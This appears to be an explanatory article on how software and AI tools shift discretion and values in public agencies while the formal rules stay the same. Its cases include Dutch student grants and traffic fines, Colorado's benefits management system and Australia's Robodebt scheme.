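# How AI Tools Change the Values and Discretion of Institutions While the Rules Stay the Same

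## What does it mean for an institution's values to change while its rules stay the same?

Officials at public agencies such as welfare offices, tax authorities and child protection services apply statutes and published policies to one person at a time. Over the last half century, many agencies have moved much of that work onto electronic forms and software, and more recently onto systems that learn from data. These moves can change an agency's conduct a good deal, even when the law stays the same.

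A small administrative change can alter an institution's values while its rules stay the same. In an invented example, a housing benefit rule sets an income limit but lets the office pay above it "in cases of hardship". For years, claimants have explained troubles such as a funeral or a broken boiler in a letter or at the counter, and caseworkers have approved about 60 of every 1,000 claims on hardship grounds. Then the office introduces an online form with fields for income, rent and household size, but none for hardship. The hardship clause is still in force, and a claimant who went to court might well win. But few claimants have heard of the clause, and caseworkers no longer learn about their troubles. Within a year, the office has stopped making exceptions.

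Whether that office has changed its values depends on where one looks for them.

### Discretion and the policy that citizens meet

The hardship clause gave caseworkers discretion, the freedom to choose among lawful courses of action in a particular case. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of how officials use that freedom. Lipsky's "street-level bureaucrats" are public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, judges, welfare workers and the police officers who decide whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook. The book's most extreme example is prison guards, who report inmates for "silent insolence" and largely decide for themselves what counts as an insolent look.

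Lipsky argues that many people enter these jobs wanting to help individuals, but their caseloads make individual treatment impossible. So they invent routines for sorting people into types and rationing their own time. Together, these routines make up what the agency does, and in Lipsky's words they "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Lipsky recognized that legislators and senior administrators limit officials' discretion by fixing benefit levels and categories of eligibility. Within those limits, though, some American cities ran welfare punitively and others liberally under the same statutes. Lipsky also asked why welfare administration seemed to hold down the number of people who sought help, since welfare workers did not generally tell anyone not to apply, and the explanation had to lie in the workers' daily practices.

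If routines are the policy, then changing the routines changes the policy. An electronic form is a routine that the caseworker did not invent and cannot change. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described agencies where staff had to enter client data into fixed templates and where digital decision trees had sharply cut their discretion. Much of that discretion passed to the people who designed the software. A caseworker could once soften a rule for one person, but *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) points out that somebody has to redesign the system to soften a coded rule.

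Officials' discretion could be unfair under the older arrangement. Bovens and Zouridis recall that when Dutch officials awarded student grants by personal judgment, they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel (2026) models discretion as something frontline workers ration over time, and finds that they override recommendations at the highest rate on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. A statute would be unlikely to favour Monday's applicants over Thursday's. A tool that ends exceptions may therefore end some favouritism along with the mercy, so any term for the change has to leave open whether it was an improvement.

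### Stated values, values in use, and drift

An institution's formal rules are the statutes, regulations and published policies that lay down what it must do. Manuals, software settings and targets are not formal rules, although staff may feel more bound by a target than by a statute. The institution's stated values are what it says it pursues, for instance in a mission statement. Its values in use are what its pattern of decisions shows it to pursue. In the invented office, the formal rules and stated values stayed the same after the new form was introduced, but the values in use changed. The office used to give up some speed and uniformity for the sake of people in trouble, and it no longer does.

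One refusal is little evidence of an institution's values in use, since it may have been the right decision. Those values show up over many cases, in who gets an exception, whom the agency investigates and who bears the consequences of its mistakes. Dedyaev, who compares six American welfare systems, uses the last of these as the main indicator, particularly for false positives (cases that a tool flags wrongly, such as an honest claimant marked as a likely fraudster). Dedyaev classes a system as oriented towards support if the state absorbs the consequences, and towards control if the recipient has to.

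Inferring an institution's values from patterns in its decisions can be misleading, because those patterns also change for other reasons. If rents fall, hardship payments will probably fall too, even if nobody's priorities have changed. A claim about values in use therefore needs a comparison of similar cases.

Value drift does not require a breach of the rules, because it is measured against an office's own earlier practice. The word "hardship" is vague, so an office that finds hardship in 6% of claims and an office that finds it in none may both be within the law. Vague and conflicting goals make drift easier. Lipsky noted that welfare reform kept foundering because the public wanted both less harassment of recipients and more scrutiny of them. An institution that professes both aims can shift its emphasis from one to the other without officially abandoning either.

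Value drift is a lasting change in an institution's values in use that nobody with authority openly decided on. A bad month or a temporary backlog doesn't count, because the change must last. The change is not openly decided if no published decision names it, even if many people know about it. The caseworkers can see that hardship payments have stopped, and the project team may even have recorded its choice of fields in its minutes. Someone may also have wanted the change, such as a manager under pressure to cut spending who was glad to see the field go. But nobody with authority has published a document announcing that the office will stop making exceptions, which would allow other people to object.

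The sociologist Robert Merton offers one reason why such documents are rare. He observed in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957) that bureaucracies may debate their policies in public but almost entirely avoid public discussion of their techniques. Most people would regard the layout of a form as technique.

### Changes that resemble value drift

If parliament had repealed the hardship clause, claimants would have lost the same money, but there would have been a vote, a date and a minister to answer for it. The difference between such an open policy change and one that leaves the rules intact is who can contest it and how.

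Suppose instead that the designers had included a hardship field but a programming fault hid it. That would be a software error, and the agency would presumably acknowledge and fix it once someone pointed it out. Value drift is harder to report because the system works as its designers specified. The boundary is not sharp, though. If an agency leaves a fault in place for years and bases its budget and staffing on the results, the fault has become the way the agency treats people.

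Function creep is also a different kind of change. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, describes it as the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes and stresses that it is imperceptible while it happens. It would be function creep if the housing office began to pass its income records to the police, but the hardship form never acquired a second use. Dedyaev also distinguishes function creep, in which a system comes to do more things, from the shift Dedyaev studies, in which the institution's purpose stays the same.

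Political scientists use a related term, policy drift, for cases where a policy's effects change because nobody updates its rules to fit new circumstances (Galvin and Hacker, 2020, *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*). *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the standard example of the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it. Value drift differs because the change is in the institution's own working practice rather than in the world outside it.

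Hacker and colleagues contrast policy drift with conversion, in which people redirect a rule to a purpose its makers did not have. Corporations did this when they persuaded federal courts to apply the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, a law against business trusts, to labour unions. Conversion is closer than drift to the hardship case, but in conversion identifiable people press for the new purpose, whereas the designers of a form may have had no opinion about hardship. Galvin and Hacker mention in passing another less visible way an unrevised policy can change, through a shift in how frontline staff use their discretion. Most of the value drift that tools cause is probably of this kind.

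The phrase "value drift" has a separate meaning in research on language models. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses it to describe how early versions of GPT-3 tended to replace the values in texts they reworked. For example, GPT-3 turned Australia's gun legislation, which was framed around public safety, into a warning about lost liberty. This kind of drift occurs between a text and a model's version of it, and need not involve an institution.

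### Goal displacement, the older idea

Sociologists described something close to value drift well before agencies had computers. In a 1940 essay, reprinted in the 1957 book, Merton described how an organisation's means can take the place of its ends. A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave reliably, so it cultivates strict devotion to the rules and rewards it with promotion and a pension. Officials then come to treat the rules as absolute and stop relating them to any purpose. They adapt badly to cases the rule-makers did not foresee, and the habits that generally make the office efficient cause it to fail in those cases. Merton called this displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

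Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared his intention to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Byrd's expedition took him to Antarctica on an American-flagged ship, to a base on land that Americans had explored, occupied and claimed. The naturalization bureau held that he had been out of the country and so had not met the requirement. Merton uses the term "bureaucratic virtuoso" for an official who never forgets a rule and therefore cannot help many clients.

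Merton attributed this rigidity to officials' emotional attachment to their rules. The caseworkers in the hypothetical office need not share that attachment. They may be eager to help but have nowhere in the software to enter the reason. Software can therefore produce the rigidity Merton described even when the staff are flexible, and hiring kinder people or training them better would do little to fix it.

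Numbers, like rules, can displace goals. The usual reference is Peter Blau's *The dynamics of bureaucracy* (1963), a study of two government agencies first published in 1955. In Lipsky's retelling, a public employment agency was evaluated by its placement rate, and its counsellors shifted their effort from people who were hard to place to those who were easy to place. Martin's *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements* summarises a similar case from a 1956 article by V. F. Ridgway. Managers judged employment interviewers by the number of interviews they held, and the interviewers held quick ones and placed very few applicants. In both cases the statistic measured only part of the job and staff neglected the rest, though neither account mentions a new mission for the office.

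Lipsky concluded that behaviour in organisations tends to drift towards whatever evaluators look at. Agencies usually look at what they can count without sitting in on meetings between workers and clients. Police officers can fill a quota of traffic tickets in a single day, and housing inspectors can visit more premises by spending less time in each. This tendency is directly relevant to software, which makes many more things countable.

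*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) also warns that once an agency defines compliance as completing standardised, machine-run steps, people can complete the steps and ignore the purpose of the rules. The paper's concern is people who exploit the procedure deliberately, whereas Merton's officials and Blau's counsellors needed no bad intent.

### Three kinds of tool

The oldest tools now in use are hand-written rules, in which programmers turn law and policy into explicit instructions, such as refusing anyone whose income is above a limit. Online forms with fixed fields are also tools of this kind. When these tools shift an agency's values, they often do so by leaving facts out.

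A risk score influences which people or cases get attention by ranking them by the predicted chance of some outcome. The score is a number from a statistical model that derives its weights from past records. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Such scores can affect which families get a closer look without any amendment to a child protection statute.

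Language models are trained on text and can summarise, draft, answer questions and, as agents, carry out tasks. They affect what an official reads and signs, and how it is worded. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that control can pass to an intermediary that sets the drafting defaults or routes the cases, while the person who decides keeps formal authority. One symptom would be that this person is given fewer options to choose from.

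In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) divide the field more finely, into five types. They separate learned models that experts can inspect from those they cannot, and they treat agents as a separate type. They also report that scholars disagree about whether hand-written rules count as artificial intelligence.

That disagreement matters because many of the well-documented cases involve hand-written rules and no machine learning. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the benefit eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California, whose failures typically came from rules that were coded wrongly or policy that was distorted in the software. The harm depended on people far from the case having decided in advance what would count, and on the official receiving a finished result, rather than on how sophisticated the program was. Both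 conditions can hold when the result comes from a risk score or a language model, so the older cases are still relevant to newer systems. They are also easier to study, since an investigator can read a coded rule and trace a refusal back to it.

Studies of rigid rules are good evidence of what happens to people when exceptions are impossible, but much weaker evidence of how often a language model would prevent them. A form without a hardship field omits hardship from every file, and anyone who looks at the form can see the gap. A language model that summarizes claimants' letters might mention hardship in one summary and omit it from the next. Researchers often overstep such limits. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system under study could support.

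## Where does discretion go when casework is digitised?

An agency that hands its casework to software still has to decide what counts as income, what proves it, and what happens to people who fit no category. Bovens and Zouridis described how these decisions moved from caseworkers to software designers in large Dutch agencies. They identified three stages, beginning with the street-level bureaucracy that Lipsky had studied.

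| Stage | What the computer does | What officials do with a single case | Who holds the discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Stores records and prints letters | Decide it, often after meeting the person | Caseworkers |
| Screen-level | Assesses the case and produces a decision | Enter data and sometimes approve the result | Mostly designers, with a little left to caseworkers |
| System-level | Gathers the data, decides and notifies the citizen | Nothing, unless the citizen complains or objects | Designers |

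In a system-level bureaucracy, software makes most of the decisions, so its designers hold the discretion that caseworkers once had. Bovens and Zouridis count legal policy staff among the designers, along with systems analysts and IT experts. When a statute uses a vague term, the designers choose a definition, and the program applies it to every applicant. Their choices can be wrong. In one case, an administrative court rejected the way designers had translated the rules on students' travel expenses.

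### Student grants

The Dutch state long gave grants to gifted students without money. The education ministry regarded a grant as more of a favour than a right, and its officials had great freedom in awarding one. They judged whether applicants were gifted enough and poor enough, and sometimes had to estimate the income of shopkeepers who kept inadequate accounts. The department gave women less on the grounds that they could sew. Most officials knew their students, and some telephoned to ask how a student was getting on. That familiarity could also hurt applicants, and the department sometimes refused a student because its head had seen the student arrive by car.

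The ministry began to mechanise this work in the mid-1960s. At first the computers only stored information and printed the officers' decisions, but automating one step forced the agency to standardise the step before it. Staff had to define a fixed set of categories to print decisions from a template, and they needed a standard method of assessment to sort applicants into those categories. That assessment required a known list of facts, so the agency could standardise its questions to students too. Meanwhile the scheme was taking in more applicants, which added to the pressure for a uniform procedure.

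By the early 1980s, officers were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. In 1986, a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officers. From then on, a person assessed an application only if the student lodged an objection.

The officers had lost most of their discretion before the 1986 act took it away, and Bovens and Zouridis treat the act as formal confirmation of that change. Politicians and administrators had approved the investments in technology and various amendments to the regulations, but they never openly debated whether the overall change was desirable. Student grants are not a pure case of value drift, because the regulations were tightening during those years, but they do show that officials can keep their legal responsibility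 for a decision long after they have stopped making it.

By the mid-1990s the agency's own managers thought it had become absorbed in processing forms and had lost sight of the students. There were many complaints, and the staff disliked how repetitive their work had become. In response, the agency reorganised and introduced new computer systems, in which students entered their own data and the tax authorities supplied income figures. This removed most of the form processors as well.

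### Traffic fines

Until 1990, several people in turn could show leniency to a Dutch driver caught speeding. The police officer who stopped the car might settle for a warning, depending on the impression the driver made. If the officer wrote a ticket and the driver did not pay, a public prosecutor reviewed the case and could lower the amount or drop the matter. A judge was the last resort. All the circumstances could count, including whether the driver had a reason to hurry, had offended before or had put anyone in danger.

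Computers reached these offices in the late 1970s, but for about a decade they did little more than keep records. In 1990, the state moved traffic offences from criminal law, which required an individual judgment, to administrative law, which allowed a standard one. It introduced a large information system at the same time. Cameras now photograph the number plate, police staff enter the data, and computers at a central collection agency issue the fine. Driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast costs a fixed amount whatever the reason. Drivers can appeal to the prosecutor, though few do. At first the agency left its telephone number off the penalty notices because it did not want drivers to contact it.

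Previously, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new arrangement, the law did not permit this and the agency had no way to do it.

The cameras alone can't be blamed for that, since the rules changed openly at the same time as the technology. The changes in law and software probably reinforced each other. Bovens and Zouridis observe that statutes written as if-then conditions are easy to automate, and that agencies come under pressure to make their rules even more detailed once they have automated.

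They also thought that citizens had gained a good deal. Grants and fines no longer depended on an official's likes and dislikes, or on whether the official had seen someone arrive by car. They cite research from 2000 by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. If that is generally true, the screen-level stage may be the worst of the three for applying the law correctly.

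### When one agency's output becomes another's input

The two Dutch cases each concern a single organisation, but *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes chains of organisations. When a Dutch municipality registers a birth, it sends the data to the Social Insurance Bank, whose computer prepares a child benefit application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer decided 77% of these applications. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the case had an international aspect for which data were missing. The bank then notifies the body that pays a means-tested supplement, and that body's computers start processing the application for it.

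Income tax works in a similar way on a larger scale. Employers' payroll software calculates wages and sends them to the tax authorities through the Employee Insurance Agency. The tax authorities fill in the return and the citizen checks it. The computer decides about 90% of the 11 million returns that citizens submit each year, and software uses a set of fraud risk rules to select the rest for officials to decide.

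A tax decision also fixes a person's official income, which goes into a national database for other agencies to use. Those agencies usually do not check the substance of the data, and they may reuse a figure even if their definitions only roughly match the tax agency's.

Suppose a payroll clerk records a tenant's bonus twice. The tenant's tax return then overstates their income, and an office that helps poor tenants with their rent reduces its payment. An official there may have some discretion over how to treat a tenant in difficulty, but receives the tenant's income as a settled fact. The clerk's entry determined the reduction, though the clerk had no reason to think about rent.

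The agencies count on citizens to find such errors, since people can see the data on a pre-filled form before the decision. Zouridis and colleagues note that the procedure for getting data corrected does not always work well. Undoing a decision is harder still. The law often lets an agency correct a mistake retroactively, but in the systems they studied, staff could not delete the code for a withdrawn decision and could only add a note that it was wrong.

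*Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (Peeters and Widlak, 2023) studies the Dutch daycare benefit scandal, in which the state wrongly accused tens of thousands of citizens of welfare fraud and shut them out of benefits. The new term in its title, "infrastructure-level bureaucracy", is useful because no single agency's designers control what happens along a chain of agencies.

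Within single agencies, too, designers do not always hold the discretion. The child benefit and income tax systems had both grown by additions over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. Someone once chose those rules, but if they can no longer be found, nobody is exercising discretion over them in any useful sense.

Elsewhere the designers are active and have gained influence. The traffic fine agency housed a small group of software developers in a separate building and left them free to think up improvements. Managers must approve each proposal, but the group still steers much of the development. Data analysts, who search the records for patterns and suggest whom to check, have similar freedom. Ministers and senior managers keep the same legal authority over all these people that they had over caseworkers. Zouridis and colleagues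 say researchers have yet to establish how far ministers and managers use that authority.

### Softening a rule for one person or for everyone

A caseworker can soften a rule for one person and still apply it as written to the next, but a change to a coded rule applies to everyone who meets the new condition.

In the case of the missing traffic sign, a prosecutor who believed the driver could lower that driver's fine without changing anyone else's. To get the same result from a program, its designers would have to think of missing signs in advance, decide what counts as proof, provide somewhere to record it and work out how to deal with drivers who lie. That effort may be worthwhile for a common problem but often won't be for a rare one, so people with unusual problems will tend to get the general rule.

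Digitised systems can spread harshness as widely as mercy. The department head who resented a student's car harmed one student at a time, whereas a designer who defines "income" too broadly harms every applicant the definition affects. A designer who corrects the definition helps all later applicants at once, which no single caseworker could do. Bovens and Zouridis describe rigidity as a new form of arbitrariness. The system leaves out relevant facts, while the older problem was officials considering irrelevant ones.

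An agency can reduce the problem by putting a person back into the process. Bovens and Zouridis recommended hardship clauses and a charter guaranteeing that a staff member will assess anyone's individual situation on request. But exceptions of this kind start with a complaint. The officer at the roadside could see that a driver was distressed without the driver having to apply for anything. To use an appeal route, the driver must know that it exists and be able to argue the case in writing. Anyone who can't do both gets the standard decision, as did the claimants in the invented housing office who had never heard of the hardship clause.

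### Discretion that stays at the front line

Other researchers doubt that discretion leaves the front line so completely. Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), as summarised by Zouridis and colleagues, examined two Dutch cases and concluded that operational staff still had room for interpretation. In their view, technology had hidden this discretion rather than moved it. Legal advisers and managers used to have personal contact with the staff who handled cases. Information technology replaced much of that contact with written instructions, reports and management information systems, which do not show how an official reached a judgment.

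Officials can still exercise judgment unnoticed, for example when they enter data. A benefits form might offer "single" and "cohabiting" to a claimant whose partner stays four nights a week. The official who ticks one box has more or less decided the case, and the computer only works out the amount. Zouridis and colleagues accept that in complex areas of law, staff can still shape what they feed into a system to get the outcome they want. This makes an institution's values in use hard to establish, because the records will show a rule applied uniformly, while the leniency or strictness lies in how officials described the facts.

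In *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, Evans and Harris (2004) give another argument against the idea that discretion is vanishing. Many writers on British social work believed that managers' rules had ended professional judgment. Evans and Harris reply that more rules may create more discretion, because somebody has to decide which rule applies. If a person with mental health problems refuses to go into hospital, a social worker may see a refusal of necessary treatment, which points to the Mental Health Act, or a request for better services at home, which points to community care law. Evans and Harris borrow the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of discretion to the hole in a doughnut, an open area that exists only because of the restrictions around it. Discretion comes in degrees, and they consider it neither good nor bad in itself.

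The argument applies only partly to software. Evans and Harris were writing mainly about managers, whose rules a person still has to apply. A program applies its own rules, so the official loses the chance to decide that a rule does not fit. Discretion remains in the step before, when someone turns a person's circumstances into entries on a form. When the data come directly from another agency's computer, that step disappears too.

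Buffat (2015) gave the two sides of this debate their usual names in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*. The "curtailment thesis" is that technology reduces or abolishes frontline discretion, and the "enablement thesis" is that it gives officials and citizens additional resources for action. Both can be true of one office, since better information may help an official who has fewer options. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that digitalised policies gave frontline workers more information about people's situations, but the workers used the digital tool only partly and favoured the traditional relationship with their clients. This finding doesn't fit neatly into either thesis.

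The survey in *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) provides some weak quantitative evidence. It covered 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors, 82 of whom used a system called INSPECT. The system turned their observations into a verdict, which they could depart from only with a supervisor's permission. INSPECT users reported slightly less discretion than other inspectors, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (standardised coefficient −0.09, p = 0.07). They also described themselves as somewhat stricter about rules and, though the evidence for this is weaker, as more willing to consider the opinions of others, such as colleagues. The survey found no clear difference in how far the two groups explained the rules to businesses or weighed mitigating circumstances.

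The inspectors' sense of having less discretion did not explain their stricter style, so the software may affect conduct in some other way, perhaps by drawing attention to the topics it covers. The measure of discretion was also weak, because it consisted of one question about whether the inspectorate's "intervention policy" felt like a harness, with no mention of the software. Since the survey compared users with non-users at one point in time, the two groups may also have differed before INSPECT was introduced.

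### Where the shift to designers holds

Bovens and Zouridis extended their argument from student grants only to agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. They left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would change in the same way. Whether casework can be automated depends largely on how the law is written. Child benefit depends mainly on facts such as a child's age, which a program can test, whereas a law that tells an official to weigh several interests is much harder to program.

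Later reviews broadly support this limit. *Digital Discretion* (Busch and Henriksen, 2018) concluded that street-level bureaucracy was shrinking as more officials operated computers instead of meeting clients. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) compared 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025 and found large differences between sectors. Discretion had shrunk most in employment services, where officials sort jobseekers into standard categories. Polish employment officers could formally override the system's classification but did so in fewer than 4% of cases, and the main choices had passed to the policymakers who designed the scoring. In Estonia's unemployment insurance fund, the law left nothing to interpret, so only the legislators who wrote it exercised discretion.

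Portugal was an exception within the same sector. Its employment officers kept a great deal of discretion, apparently because the tool was immature, poorly integrated into their work and built on data from 2009 and 2010. Installing a system does not transfer discretion to its designers if staff have little reason to use it.

Putri and Syahrina rank policing as the sector where discretion continued most strongly, but they had only one policing study to go on. It covered Dutch national security decision-makers, who regarded the system as non-binding support and refused to become "rubber stampers". Patrol officers may be in a different position. Zouridis and colleagues point out that algorithms already determine where some police forces send their officers, who may therefore still use their own judgment about the people they meet but have less say over whom they meet. Cameras have also taken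 over much of the police work of catching speeding drivers. Whether work moves to system designers seems to depend on the task, even within one profession.

Welfare offices can also be at more than one stage at once. In *The Digital Welfare State*, a qualitative study of Rotterdam, Kersing (2026) places frontline officials in a "frontline-screen-level network". Discretion can narrow even when no decisions are written into software. In *Automating street-level discretion*, a research review, Northcott (2025) lists closer monitoring from above and the loss of face-to-face meetings among the ways technology changes discretion, along with standardised processes and decision support. Northcott also found that officials resist standardisation in various ways.

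Studies may disagree partly because they looked at different technologies. *ICT and discretion* (2023), a scoping review of work published between 2017 and 2022, found that few studies described in detail what the technology did. A form that blocks an exception and a database that helps an official find one could both be called "digitalisation" in these studies.

Child protection is the hardest sector to classify. Putri and Syahrina describe a study of an American child welfare agency that used a scoring algorithm called CANS. In the study, 80% of practitioners said the algorithm contradicted their expertise and made them "data brokers" instead of decision-makers, which suggests that it curtailed their discretion. But some caseworkers also manipulated the scores they entered to increase foster-care payments. They had lost much of their recognised authority to judge cases but had found an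 unofficial way to influence payments, which a supervisor reading the file would have difficulty noticing.

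## How can a rule change in effect when it is written into software?

Programmers who turn a statute into code have to fill its gaps before anyone applies under it. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that programmers make policy when they do this, usually without meaning to. Computer languages have a smaller vocabulary than English, and programmers seldom know much about welfare law. Citron therefore thought turning a policy into code was more likely to alter its meaning than translating it into another human language.

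Under American administrative law, an agency usually has to seek public comment before it makes a rule, and it has to give notice and offer a hearing when it decides a person's case. When a rule changes in the coding, the agency doesn't seek comment, because nobody there thinks of the rule as new. A claimant can still ask for a hearing, but will struggle to find out whether the computer used the wrong facts or the wrong rule. Citron also warned that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right.

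### Colorado's incorrect rules

Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to decide who qualified for food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. State programmers wrote the policy into tables, and a contractor built the engine that applied them. By April 2007 they had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system, which made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

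One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". A third stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. But some errors favoured claimants. The system gave food stamps to college students who worked fewer hours than federal law required, and in 2008 Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million for food stamp errors, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026).

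Colorado's error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9% before the software's launch to 7.4% a year after it, when the national rate was 5.5%. Because the errors went in both directions, they look more like poor work than new priorities. Colorado is therefore good evidence that a rule can change in effect without anyone deciding to change it, but weak evidence that such changes favour any particular value.

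The time the state took to correct the rules shows its priorities more clearly. A newspaper reported on the cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not fix the rule affecting them until March 2007. In the meantime, eligibility workers typed fictitious data into the system to get around its errors. Colorado still uses the system, and the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) puts the cost of the firm that maintains its programming at $30 million to $50 million a year. At those prices, an agency has some reason to put off a correction that would help only a few people.

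### What a statute leaves the programmer to decide

If a programmer defines a vague word such as "hardship" as, say, two months of unpaid rent, the agency gains predictability but loses the flexibility to respond to other kinds of trouble. Programmers can keep that flexibility by leaving the judgment to a person. When Citron wrote, Florida's benefits system had an eligibility worker interview the claimant by telephone, decide the question of hardship, and enter the answer, and the program did the rest. This approach requires an interview for each claimant.

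Sometimes the law depends on a fact that no database holds, such as who actually lives with whom. The programmer may use a recorded proxy instead, such as people's registered addresses. The agency can then check far more cases, and faster, but the checks are less accurate for anyone whose circumstances don't match the records.

When data is missing, an agency has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. A caseworker with an incomplete file can ring the claimant, but a program needs an instruction to pay, refuse, or stop and ask someone. If it pays, the agency loses some money to people who did not qualify. If it refuses, claimants who can't produce documents lose out, often the people whose lives are in most disorder.

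When an official "may" do something under a statute, both doing it and not doing it are lawful. A program that can only do it turns "may" into "must" and leaves no room to judge whether the action is proportionate. A program can also do the opposite and never grant something that an official may grant. Citron describes Medicaid systems that were billed for twelve services where policy normally covered ten. They paid for ten, and nobody considered whether exceptional circumstances justified the other two unless the provider asked for a review.

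When programmers leave out a rule's exceptions to simplify the software, the people whom legislators meant to protect lose that protection. The American food stamp law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. Citron feared that programmers might code the three-month limit and omit the exceptions. Some online forms have had similar omissions. In 2005 Florida's application made people choose their status from a menu with no entry for a relative claiming on a child's behalf. State law entitled those relatives to claim, but they could not apply because the state accepted applications only through the website. A New York food stamp menu likewise had no entry for "battered qualifying alien", a category of abused immigrants who were eligible.

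The change sometimes comes from frontline staff rather than programmers. Citron notes that an agency may automate its frontline staff's own routines, in which case the software preserves a change that the staff had already made.

Choices like these may become harder to find in the code. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues) mentions a state agency that claims its AI system "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. Such a system may have no line of code where someone dropped an exception.

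### Robodebt

Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight, and recipients report their earnings as they go. The tax office, however, had records of what people earned in a whole year.

In 2015 the Department of Human Services began using those annual figures to look for people who had under-reported their wages, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes the procedure in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The computer divided a person's annual pay evenly among the fortnights of the year and compared each share with what the person had reported for that fortnight. If the share was larger, the department inferred that the person had hidden income and asked them to prove otherwise. If they did not, it demanded part of the benefit back.

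A simplified example shows how this could create a debt from nothing. Suppose the benefit rules ignore the first A$150 that a person earns in a fortnight and withdraw 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no income, which she reports correctly. Her pay for the year is A$13,000, and averaging spreads it over 26 fortnights:

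- Average income: A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight
- Benefit apparently overpaid: (A$500 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$175 a fortnight
- Debt for 13 fortnights on benefit: A$175 × 13 = A$2,275

She owes nothing, but the department would ask her for A$2,275.

The same calculation can also miss a real overpayment. Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight during 13 fortnights on benefit but reports only A$500, and earns nothing during the rest of the year, when he is off benefit. His average over the year is A$500 a fortnight, which matches his reports, so the computer finds no discrepancy even though he was overpaid A$250 each fortnight he was on benefit. Averaging was therefore a poor way to detect under-reporting, as well as being harsh on people who had not under-reported.

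Income averaging works for someone whose pay never varies. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady pay. Averaging suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Whiteford had warned about the problem in 2017. In the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

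Averaging would have done much less harm if the department had used it only to pick files for an official to check. The worst damage came from combining a bad proxy with a default that went against the recipient. Whoever claims a debt normally has to show that it exists, but Robodebt made recipients show that it didn't, for periods going back to the 2010–11 tax year. A person who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from six years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. If they had lost the payslips or never answered the letter, the department treated its estimate as a debt. The scheme put recovering money ahead of paying people the right amount, and it shifted the burden of any uncertainty from the state to the recipient.

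The scheme continued despite several chances to stop it. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful. But the proposal that went to Cabinet ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. After heavy public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it was consistent with the law. Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the program kept applying it to everyone else.

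In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the legislation. The government later announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, cancel the existing ones and repay the money it had collected. It settled a class action in 2020 and agreed to a further settlement in 2025. In a 2023 press statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Prime Minister of Australia referred to more than 500,000 victims. This figure is a politician's description of a rival government's scheme, not an audited count.

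The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme did not calculate income as the Act required, often produced inaccurate results, and caused suffering to recipients and their dependants. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four of corruption.

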